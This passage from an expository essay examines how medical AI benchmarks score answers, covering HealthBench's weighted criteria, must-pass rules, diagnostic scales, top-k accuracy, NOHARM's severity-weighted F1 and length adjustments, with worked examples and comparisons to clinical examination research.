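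Few physicians would say that those four items together outweigh the referral, but a panel that weights each criterion separately never has to make that comparison. The panel can check its weights by writing a few incomplete answers, ranking them by judgment, and seeing whether the points give the same order.

The best-known checklist of this kind is HealthBench, the OpenAI collection whose physician graders disagreed on more than a fifth of their shared judgments. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. They have several turns, cover many languages, and include questions from both patients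 and health workers. OpenAI selected them for difficulty and sorted them into seven themes, such as emergencies and handling uncertainty. The criteria fall under five headings, which National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes scoring in two stages. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, never zero, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets it, with no half marks. The first stage scores each conversation with the same formula as the headache checklist. The second takes the plain average over conversations, so a conversation with three criteria counts as much as one with thirty. One criterion therefore has more influence on a short checklist. For example, 10 points are 29% of the headache checklist's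 35 points, but would be 10% of a checklist worth 100.

Because HealthBench limits each criterion to 10 points, a panel also could not have raised the emergency referral to 30. It would have had to lower the points for everything else or write several criteria that reward the referral.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists some of the criteria for scoring answers to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for telling the user how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it does not advise seeking professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or numbness develops. If these were the only criteria, the maximum would be 15. An answer with the posture advice and the tip about calls but no warning would score (9 + 6 − 5) ÷ 15 = 67%, while one with the posture advice and the warning but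 no tip would score 9 ÷ 15 = 60%. On these three criteria, a tip about phone habits is worth slightly more than a warning about possible nerve damage, though other criteria in the full list may correct this.

The penalty in that example is for omitting the warning, and the physicians could just as easily have written it as a reward for including it. The choice affects the score. If the headache panel replaced the 10 points for sending the patient to the emergency department with a 10-point penalty for failing to do so, the maximum would fall from 35 to 25. X would score 14/25 (56%) instead of 69%, and Y would score 15/25 (60%) instead of 71%. Both scores would drop and the gap between them would widen a little, even though the checklist's medical content would be the same.

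*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks with the same formula, describes this problem and normalizes its scores for each category of criteria partly to reduce it. One way to normalize is to measure where an answer's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals. By this measure, X scores 32/43 (74%) and Y scores 33/43 (77%), whichever way the panel words the referral. Without a correction like this, scores are hard to compare across checklists with different mixtures of rewards and penalties.

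Penalties can push a total below zero, and papers differ in how they score this. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* and *OPD Before RL* both allow a negative score for a HealthBench conversation, whereas the procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises it to 0. If a model scores 80% on one case and gives the harmful headache answer that earned −17% on another, its average is 31% with the negative score and 40% if that score is raised to 0. Raising negative scores to 0 gives dangerous answers the same score as useless ones, which most benefits models that are occasionally dangerous.

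### Must-pass criteria

A must-pass criterion removes the trade-off. The answer has to meet it, and only then do the other points count:

result = fail if the answer misses any must-pass criterion; otherwise, the ordinary score

This rule makes sense if nothing else in the answer could make up for the missing item, which is a reasonable view of the emergency referral. A clear explanation does little for a patient who stays at the clinic with a bleeding blood vessel. Under the rule, X passes with 69% of the points and Y fails with 71%.

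Under the must-pass rule, a single judgment can decide whether an answer passes. If two graders disagree about whether Y's "urgent scan" implies going to an emergency department, one passes the answer and the other fails it. Under weighted points, the same disagreement would change Y's score by 29 percentage points. Researchers who use the rule therefore need a few must-pass criteria that graders can apply consistently. As the number of these criteria grows, more answers fail and the rule becomes closer to all-or-nothing scoring. If an answerer meets each must-pass criterion 90% of the time, independently, 10% of answers fail with one criterion, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

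A pass rate doesn't distinguish among failing answers. An answer that missed only the referral would count the same as one that recommended painkillers and bed rest. Reporting the average score alongside the pass rate preserves that information.

### A study with mostly critical criteria

Ismail and colleagues weighted criteria from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), without penalties, and divided the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all criteria. Their main result, which they call an inversion of clinical priority, is that pass rates were 80% to 90% on the criteria with the lowest weight but 32% to 42% on those with the highest. That would be a serious finding for anyone who relies on a single average, but the numbers behind it are uneven.

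Only 10 of the 184 criteria had a weight of 1, so the difference between meeting 80% and 90% of them is one criterion. The models met similar shares of the criteria with a weight of 3 (27% to 45%) and a weight of 4 (24% to 38%), so performance did not fall steadily as importance rose. They did well on the ten easy items and badly on nearly everything else. Most of the ten were probably about presentation, since every model met all five style criteria and seven of the eight on following instructions.

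All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), and 33 of those 55 came from one case, a patient pregnant with twins who had asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Without that case, the figure is 22 of 70 (31%). The main question in the case was whether to use labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways. The clinicians wanted an answer that weighed the danger to the lungs against the benefit, but the models simply ruled the drug out. Ruling it out may also have lost them later points that depended on the same decision.

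Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, so low scores were certain. They also tested no clinicians, so the study doesn't show whether physicians working alone would have missed many of the same critical points.

Weighting the criteria had little effect on the scores because 108 of the 184 criteria (59%) had the highest weight, and these carried 70% of the points. Claude met 45% of the criteria and earned 43% of the weighted points, GPT met 36% and earned 34%, and Gemini met 33% and earned 31%. A must-pass rule would not have helped either, because every answer would have failed.

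Some of the critical criteria would be hard to capture with a rule that mainly rewards including more. In a case about a burst aorta at a hospital without vascular surgeons, the models had to say that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped during transfer. None did, and listing more sensible interventions would not have met this criterion.

### Ordered scales

An ordered scale has a few levels, from worst to best, and the grader picks the one that fits. Researchers use such scales most often for diagnoses, where an answer can be close without being right. The usual one comes from Bond, Schwartz and Weaver (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, which compared the diagnostic computer programs of the time. Graders give one score to the whole differential diagnosis:

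| Bond score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close to it, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing related |

The scale has no score of 1, so a list with a loosely related condition gets 40% of the maximum while an unrelated list gets nothing. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, numbered the lowest level 1 instead of 0, which can change an average. Suppose one model lists the exact diagnosis in half its cases and nothing related in the other half, while another always lists a closely related condition but never the exact diagnosis. On the original scale, the first model averages 2.5 and the second averages 3. If the lowest level is 1, both average 3.

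Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which nobody has established. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the *Science* study with emergency department cases, avoided this in its main comparisons by counting scores of 4 and 5 as correct and all others as wrong. By that measure, the first invented model gets 50% and the second gets 0%. On the headache case, X and Y would both score 5, because both name the bleed and the scale has no points for what the clinic should do about it.

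Studies define "partly correct" differently. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, gives a diagnosis 2 points if correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. An answer earns 1 point if it is so nearly right that the difference would not have changed the treatment, or if it lists several suspected major conditions, one of which is correct. These answers score the same, although the first leads to the right treatment and the second may not.

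A median score can also be misleading when the scale has only three levels. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios*, gave treatment recommendations 10 points if they followed guidelines, 5 if they were partly correct and 0 otherwise. The median score over 50 cases was 10 for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3 Sonnet, both old models now. The difference between the models was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.45), and their averages were closer, at about 6.6 and 5.3 judging by the centers of the confidence intervals. Different scores on a few cases can move the median by 5 points, half the range of the scale.

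The R-IDEA score gives partial credit for clinical notes, with up to 10 points across four parts: a summary that interprets the patient's story, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis and an explanation of the alternatives. Brodeur and colleagues used it on 20 teaching cases that revealed information in four stages, which made 80 notes for each model or physician group. OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of them, compared with 47 for GPT-4 and 28 for attending physicians. Residents got 16 perfect scores.

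A note with a perfect score may still be unsafe. Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the must-not-miss diagnoses appeared in the lists written at the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The comparison covered only 18 cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, o1-preview had a large lead on how well its notes set out their reasoning, but no clear lead on the diagnoses that matter most for safety.

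The score on the 19-point diagnostic checklist, on which three model judges differed so much, is the sum of many small ordered scales. Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the checklist in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomized trial of 50 physicians, half of whom could consult GPT-4. The physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

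| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** |

The final diagnosis is worth 2 of the 19 points, or 11%, so an answer that gets it completely wrong can still score 89%. Goh and colleagues also chose not to penalize sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. Although nobody is likely to do this, someone could propose three implausible diagnoses, argue well for and against each, suggest good next steps and score 14/19, or 74%, which was the median score of the physicians who worked without GPT-4.

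Goh and colleagues chose this design because they considered accuracy alone a shallow measure, which gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful argument. They also reported the final diagnosis separately, and that result too depended on how partly correct answers were scored. With three levels (wrong, partly correct and most correct), the odds of a better diagnosis were 1.4 times as high for physicians with GPT-4. When partly correct answers counted as right, the odds were 1.9 times as high. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

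### Credit for a diagnosis anywhere on the list

The simplest way to score a differential diagnosis is to check whether the right condition appears among the first few entries. Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy are the shares of cases in which it appears in the first one, three or ten places.

If an answerer's first guess is right 30% of the time, the second 15%, the third 10%, and each of the next seven 5%, the same lists have a top-1 score of 30%, a top-3 score of 55% and a top-10 score of 90%. The older diagnostic programs showed the same effect. In one study covered by the review *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, the right diagnosis came first in 28% of cases and among the first ten in 68%.

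A longer cutoff can also widen the gap between model and clinician. McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE, a medical model from Google, on 302 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians wrote their own lists for the same cases, at first without help. AMIE is now several generations old, but the scoring pattern is still informative.

| | AMIE | Clinicians without help | Difference |
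|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis in first place | 29.2% | 15.9% | 13.3 points |
| Right diagnosis in the first ten | 59.1% | 33.6% | 25.5 points |

The model's lead grows from 13 to 26 percentage points when the whole list counts, though the model succeeds about 1.8 times as often as the clinicians on either measure. A headline could truthfully report either lead.

The model's longer lists seem to have made little difference to its accuracy. It gave ten diagnoses per case, while the clinicians had to give at least three and typically gave six. When McDuff and colleagues cut the model's list to the length of the clinician's list in each case, its accuracy was 59.4%, 0.3 points higher than with the full list. Shortening a list can't add a correct diagnosis, so the increase presumably comes from differences in how they counted matches. To keep longer lists from having an advantage, Brodeur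 and colleagues limited every list in their emergency department comparison to five diagnoses from the start.

Whether the right diagnosis needs to come first depends on what the list is for. A list with the right answer in third place can help a doctor who wants ideas about what else to test for, but not a patient who will be treated for the first entry. One of the published cases in Brodeur and colleagues was an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium people usually catch from animals. o1-preview ranked anthrax first, tularemia second and the true infection third, and it received the full Bond score of 5. The same answer would earn nothing under top-1 scoring and probably half marks on the three-level emergency scale. Across all 143 published cases, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% and ranked it first in 52%.

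### What forty words of a case can earn

If longer lists of diagnoses make it easier to get credit, a model might score well before it has learned much about the patient. Buckley and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 only the opening of each case and then gradually more of the text. They used 50 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. A typical case presentation is about 1,080 words long. With at most about 40 of those words, GPT-5 got credit for 21 cases (42%) when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in its top ten, 7 (14%) when it had to be in the top three and 6 (12%) when it had to come first.

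In McDuff and colleagues' study, unaided clinicians had a top-10 score of 33.6% after reading the whole presentation, including its images and tables. The cases and graders were different, so this does not show that GPT-5 given 40 words outperforms a physician given the full case. But if a model can approach or exceed a score after reading only one or two sentences, that score is not good evidence of skill in working through the rest of the case.

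Given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this," GPT-5 put anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, a rare immune disease of the brain, first on its list, and it was part of the correct diagnosis. In ordinary practice this would be a poor guess, since a young woman entering a hospital almost never has that disease. But the journal prints unusual cases, and a model that has read many of them can learn which rare diseases tend to go with which patients. At least one credit looks like a grading mistake. The model judge gave full marks to a list of common heart rhythm problems for a 70-year-old woman who had a hole between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of a heart procedure.

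The 19-point checklist was even easier to satisfy. On all four cases Buckley and colleagues tested, GPT-5 scored at least 80% of the maximum after reading only the first 50 tokens of the case, or roughly 40 words. In three of the four, the correct diagnosis was not among its first three suggestions. For a man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, it suggested depression, an undetected tumor (colorectal cancer in particular) and heart failure. A high score without the correct diagnosis is possible because the final diagnosis carries so few points. It is harder to see how GPT-5 earned points for citing findings it had not yet read, unless the judge gave credit for general statements about each disease.

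Questions about what to do next needed even less text. GPT-5 reached 80% of the maximum on four of five management questions within about 40 words of the case, and on three of them within the first 10 tokens. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the questions themselves revealed much of the answer. One asks whether to drain fluid from a patient's belly and chest, and the case text is cut off partway through the word "cirrhosis." A model that knows the usual advice for cirrhosis can write a good general answer without knowing anything else about the patient.

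Buckley and colleagues conclude that such checklists "may reward good guesses rather than true clinical reasoning." The large drop from top-10 to top-3 supports this, because most of the credit came from entries far down the list. But they acknowledge that recognizing patterns is an important part of clinical reasoning. An experienced doctor also starts forming ideas from a patient's age and main complaint. The doctor then looks for findings that don't fit and drops the first idea when they appear, but these steps are harder to see in a single final score.

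The experiment also did not test physicians on the same openings. If physicians also scored well from the first 40 words, the cases or checklists would be too easy to guess. If they scored badly, GPT-5 would be skilled at early recognition, although the full-case score would still mix that skill with others. Buckley and colleagues recommend revealing each case in stages and giving credit for changing an opinion appropriately, which is close to what a script concordance test does. An easier step would be to report the score from the first 40 words next to the full-case score, so that readers can see how much the rest of the case added.

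## Missed items, harmful items and answer length

GPT-5 could score well on a case it had barely read partly because adding general advice rarely lowers the score. On most checklists, an extra sensible sentence earns points or changes nothing, unless the panel listed that advice as a mistake. The headache checklist, for example, has seven criteria that add points and only one that subtracts them.

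Suppose there are 30 sensible things to say about a patient, and a panel puts ten of them on its checklist. A physician writes down the six that seem most important, and five of them are on the list, for a score of 50%. A model writes down 24 of the 30 at random. On average, eight of those will be on the list, for a score of 80%. The physician scores 30 points lower despite choosing far better, since five of the physician's six items were on the list, compared with eight of the model's 24.

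### Omission, commission, precision and recall

An omission error is failing to recommend something that should be done, and a commission error is recommending something that should not be done. For the patient with the sudden headache, leaving out the emergency referral is an omission error, and recommending aspirin, which can make bleeding worse, is a commission error.

Two fractions measure how well an answer avoids these errors:

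precision = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all actions recommended

recall = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all appropriate actions on the list

Commission errors lower precision, and omission errors lower recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so perfect precision can't make up for very poor recall.

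In the headache example, six of the criteria are appropriate actions: emergency care, the scan, the question about blood thinners, the examination, the explanation and the warning not to drive. Answer X includes two of them and Answer Y includes five. A new answer, Z, includes all six but also includes advice to take aspirin.

| | Appropriate actions | Wrong actions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
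| Answer X | 2 of 6 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Answer Y | 5 of 6 | 0 | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Answer Z | 6 of 6 | 1 | 86% | 100% | 92% |

The answer with the dangerous advice ranks first, and the short answer that would have got the patient safely to a hospital ranks last by a wide margin. Counting both kinds of error is therefore not enough, because the score also has to reflect how much harm each error could do.

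### What medical examiners learned about thoroughness

Medical educators ran into this problem decades before language models existed. From the 1960s, some examiners used patient management problems, written cases in which candidates chose questions, tests and treatments from a long menu and saw the result of each choice. The examiners added points for useful choices and subtracted some for harmful ones. Experienced doctors often scored no better than students or junior doctors, and sometimes worse. The usual explanation is that they went straight to the few steps needed to resolve the case and missed the points for other useful choices. In the early 1990s the Medical Council of Canada replaced patient management problems with questions that tested only a few critical decisions in each case.

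The same pattern appeared in clinical skills examinations. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues had medical students, residents and experienced family physicians interview actors who played patients. Examiners scored each interview on a yes-or-no checklist and gave it an overall rating. The experienced physicians got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

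A later study of an emergency care course, *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, compared a checklist with two broader ratings for 144 trainees. Checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the overall rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test. The two broader ratings did correlate with the knowledge test, though weakly (0.24 and 0.27). The checklist's correlations were low partly because it had poor reliability, which limits how strongly its scores can correlate with any other measure.

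Checklists do better in some other studies. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed an ultrasound examination of the heart. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished more skilled physicians from less skilled ones, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no, so examiners could give more credit for doing a step well than for merely doing it, which may explain the better result. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, a study of undergraduate examinations, found that checklist scores and ratings of broad skills were positively correlated. It recommends that checklists contain only items that separate good clinicians from weak ones.

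Examiners also know the problem with Answer Y, which earns nearly all the small points but misses the essential one. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* lists among the criticisms of OSCEs that a candidate can miss something essential and still pass the station.

This evidence applies only partly to written plans. An experienced physician who skips an interview question may already know the answer from what the patient has said, whereas one who leaves a treatment out of a written plan may have forgotten it. A low checklist score can therefore reflect efficiency or an oversight, and the two are easier to tell apart if physicians have judged what would happen to the patient without each item.

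### How NOHARM rates harm

Wu and colleagues asked physicians for that judgment when they built NOHARM, the benchmark based on 100 specialist consultations. They first asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case, which produced 17,278 options. A physician merged the duplicates with help from two of those models, and physicians checked the remaining options for plausibility. That left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.

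Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. They considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost.

| Rating | Meaning | If the answer gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should be recommended | Severe harm from omission |
| 8 | Should be recommended | Moderate harm from omission |
| 7 | Should be recommended | Mild harm from omission |
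| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm level |
| 3 | Should not be recommended | Mild harm from commission |
| 2 | Should not be recommended | Moderate harm from commission |
| 1 | Should not be recommended | Severe harm from commission |

For a simple urinary infection, appropriate actions might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Inappropriate ones might include an opioid painkiller or a referral to the emergency department, although that referral would be essential for the sudden headache.

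An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. If they disagreed, Wu and colleagues lowered its harm by one level, so an action with ratings of 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate. This prevents a single physician's rating from making an error severe, but it also excludes from the severe category actions that two of the three considered vital.

The physicians' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That range is loose for measuring harm, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would all fall within it while placing the same omission at three different levels of harm. However, the ratings were identical or nearly identical in 84% of cases.

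The main score is a severity-weighted F1. Mild errors have weight 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. An uncertain action has a third of the normal weight. An answer gets half credit for an action that is partly right, such as the correct drug at the wrong dose. Suppose the three physicians rated emergency care and the scan 9, the question about blood thinners and the examination 8, the explanation and the driving warning 7, and aspirin 1. The appropriate actions are then worth 24 + 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 66 points.

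| | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Weighted F1 | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 48/48 = 100% | 48/66 = 73% | 84% | 0 |
| Answer Y | 42/42 = 100% | 42/66 = 64% | 78% | 1 |
| Answer Z | 66/90 = 73% | 66/66 = 100% | 85% | 1 |

With the weights applied, X scores higher than Y and almost as high as Z. The last column corresponds to Wu and colleagues' other main result, the share of cases in which an answer contains at least one severe error. X is clearly the best of the three by that measure. In the weighted F1, as in any combined score, Z's complete coverage still offsets its dangerous advice.

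Wu and colleagues did not have physicians choose the ratio of 1 to 8 to 24. They tried many sets of weights and took the lowest ones for which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it gives no reason to think that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The score also favors long answers. Precision counts only recommendations that match an action on the list, so an unlisted recommendation carries no penalty. Uncertain actions lower the score very little, since 72 of them weigh as much as one severe error. Wu and colleagues note that many wasteful actions fall into this uncertain group. An answer can therefore include many doubtful tests with almost no effect on its score.

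### What the models got wrong

Wu and colleagues studied 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

They compared these figures with a "do nothing" reference, an imaginary answer that recommends no action. It makes no commission errors but omits every needed action, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, an answer could cause severe harm only by recommending something wrong. The worst model's 24.6% is about two-thirds of the rate for recommending nothing, and the best model's 2.9% is less than a tenth of it.

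More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly all models had lower recall than precision. Bad recommendations were much less common, but one appears in a published example about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model than GPT-5.5, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the judge found no errors in its answer.

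A model may know that an action is needed but not mention it because it wasn't asked for a complete plan. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' answers without special instructions to their answers when asked for a complete plan in about 200 or 500 words. Asking for a complete plan raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of the specialized clinical tools, which probably had suitable instructions built in. Some of the omissions therefore came from how the researchers phrased the question.

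Wu and colleagues describe the models' safety percentages as indicators for this set of cases, not as rates of harm in real care. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a real patient's doctor might still provide.

### Physicians with and without AI

The randomized study used the same cases and scoring. The 101 physicians worked in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine or general practice, and 51 of them were at academic medical centers. Each wrote two plans under each of three conditions (no AI, GPT-5.4 or any tool), for a total of 606. Without AI, they could still use the internet and reference works. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions between physicians so that practice or fatigue would not favor any of them. The physicians' instructions closely matched the request for completeness that the models had received.

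The improvement with AI was statistically significant in both conditions that allowed its use. Not everyone who had access to AI used it, and the difference was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans written with AI to plans written without it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison by assigned condition, because physicians who chose to consult AI may have differed from the others in skill or had harder cases.

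Physicians with AI may still have scored below the leading models partly because they sent GPT-5.4 only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. They see this as a sign that people and AI make different mistakes and could work together better.

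That may be true, but the scoring would produce much of this result anyway. Combining two lists can't lower recall, and it lowers precision only when one of the lists contains inappropriate actions, which were much less common than omissions. Two physicians who pooled their plans would probably also outscore either one alone. The calculation also can't distinguish a physician who overlooked a useful suggestion from one who read it and decided the plan was better without it. The study could have separated these cases by asking physicians why they left out each suggestion.

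The list may also have favored the models. Language models generated its actions, so an action that only a physician would think of may be missing and would earn nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using general-purpose models for the options and the grading could bias the results toward such models, but they point out that the specialized clinical tools still scored higher. That result eases concern about bias in comparisons between AI systems more than in comparisons with physicians.

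### Advice that is implied but not written

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model judge was very strict about omissions and often recorded an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. In the headache example, Answer X sends the patient to an emergency department, where the staff will measure blood pressure, examine the patient and ask about blood thinners. A strict grader gives X no credit for these steps. A grader who accepted them as implied would raise X's weighted recall from 73% to 97% and its F1 from 84% to 98%, well ahead of Y and Z.

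They reply that the reader is partly at fault. In their view, an omission matters because of how a clinician uses the model's plan, and following the plan as if it were complete, without thinking further, is a human error. They also argue that the strictness affected all the systems alike, and that the judge agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

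The argument about equal strictness is reasonable for ranking one model against another but weaker for comparing models with physicians, who are used to writing for colleagues and probably leave more unsaid. A strict grader would then take more points from the physicians, even if both answers would lead to the same care. The kappa values don't rule this out, because graders can agree closely on whether a plan mentions something while using too strict a rule.

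Whether an answer can leave steps implied depends on who is reading it. An emergency physician doesn't need a reminder to measure blood pressure, but a patient told to "go to the emergency department" can't infer that driving there is dangerous. Even between clinicians, some implied steps need to be stated. For example, a clinic sending a patient to the emergency department may need a reminder to ask about blood thinners, because the patient could lose consciousness on the way and be unable to answer later.

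### How length adjustment works

Instead of changing the checklist, some researchers correct the final score for length. OpenAI does this for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document for that model, explains that long answers have more chances to meet criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful or safer. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different levels of wordiness and measured how much the score rose with length. It then applied a correction in a straight line:

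adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer (a little over 300 English words) unchanged, lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. For every 500 characters above or below that length, the score changes by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. The rate is 3.92 points on a set of especially hard conversations and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where every model scores about 95 and longer answers can gain almost nothing.

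The correction is large enough to change the ranking of models from the same company. The table gives the HealthBench results for OpenAI's models, the last of them from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
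| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. GPT-6 Astra, released almost a year later and far more capable, ranks second to last on raw score and first after the adjustment. The adjusted ranking seems to reflect the models' ability better, though the differences among the top few are small. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, meaning the remaining differences between leading models are mostly random, and recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing them.

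The effect is just as large for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a HealthBench score of 67.1 before adjusting for answer length with OpenAI's method and 57.8 after. At OpenAI's rate, this 9.3-point loss implies an average answer of about 3,600 characters. On HealthBench Professional, the score falls from 73.4 to 59.8, which implies about 6,600 characters, or roughly a thousand words. This 13.6-point loss is slightly larger than the raw improvement over the previous model in the series, Claude Opus 4.8, which had a raw score of 60.3.

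On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on the raw scores (73.4 to 68.2) but trails by 4.9 on the adjusted scores (59.8 to 64.7). The adjustment accounts for all of this ten-point swing. Neither gap is a clean comparison of the two companies' models, because Anthropic ran its own tests with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and a different judge can shift scores by several points.

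### What the adjustment assumes about physicians

The length adjustment matters even more when researchers compare models with physicians, because physicians' answers are usually short. Clinicians in WHBench averaged 94 words, or roughly 560 characters. On HealthBench, an answer of that length would gain about 8.6 points, while one as long as GPT-5.1's average would lose 13.3. The adjustment would therefore move the gap between them by almost 22 points in the physician's favor.

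OpenAI estimated its rate from models, and the same rate may not hold for very short answers written by people. The linear formula fails for the shortest answers, since a blank reply would gain 12 points. In the headache example, if X is 200 characters long and Y is 1,500, X would rise from 69% to 79% and Y from 71% to 74%. Most physicians would agree with the new order, but X deserves to rank higher because it sends the patient to a hospital, not because it is short. The formula would have given the same bonus to a 200-character answer that recommended painkillers.

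The rate at which scores rise with answer length also differs between models. Zhao and colleagues, whose criteria refer to passages in medical guidelines, asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of 406 cases. DeepSeek's typical answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose. On cases with an explicit clinical question, each additional 1,000 characters raised DeepSeek's score by 7.9 points and Qwen's by 4.2, on a 100-point scale. On cases built from laboratory reports, the gains were 5.2 and 5.7.

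These scores rose even though any serious safety error reduced an answer's score to zero, so the extra text gained more points than it lost through the added risk of such errors. Zhao and colleagues averaged the rates to 5.8 points per 1,000 characters and applied this figure to all ten of their models. The ranking stayed the same on the laboratory cases. It changed slightly on the others, where Kimi-K3 rose from 44.2 to 45.6 and took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which fell from 45.3 to 40.7.

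In NOHARM, too, the ranking of the models hardly changed when Wu and colleagues penalized recall in answers longer than the longest reference answer based on the experts' recommendations. However, they ran this check on answers to the 200-word request, and those answers presumably differed little in length. Neither check included physicians, so a stable ranking of models doesn't show that the gap between models and physicians would also be stable.

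### When brevity helps the patient

Length adjustment subtracts the average benefit of writing more. Some of that benefit comes from points an answer gets by luck because it mentions many things, and some comes from points it earns because the extra sentences are useful. Asking a model for a detailed answer changes both at once, and Zhao and colleagues accept that their rate mixes them. They treat the adjusted scores as a check on their results and don't think the adjustment removes the influence of length. OpenAI likewise says that longer answers can be better when the additional information is valuable.

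The length adjustment is fairly mild for an answer that makes a useful point briefly. The 2.99 percentage points deducted for 500 extra characters equal about one point on the 35-point headache checklist, so the extra text raises the score if it earns more than that. A short warning not to drive, worth two points, would easily do so, while a paragraph explaining how common headaches are would earn nothing and lose a point. But the formula deducts as much for 500 characters about a rare drug interaction that the panel forgot to list as for 500 characters of padding, even though the drug interaction could be the most valuable part of the answer.

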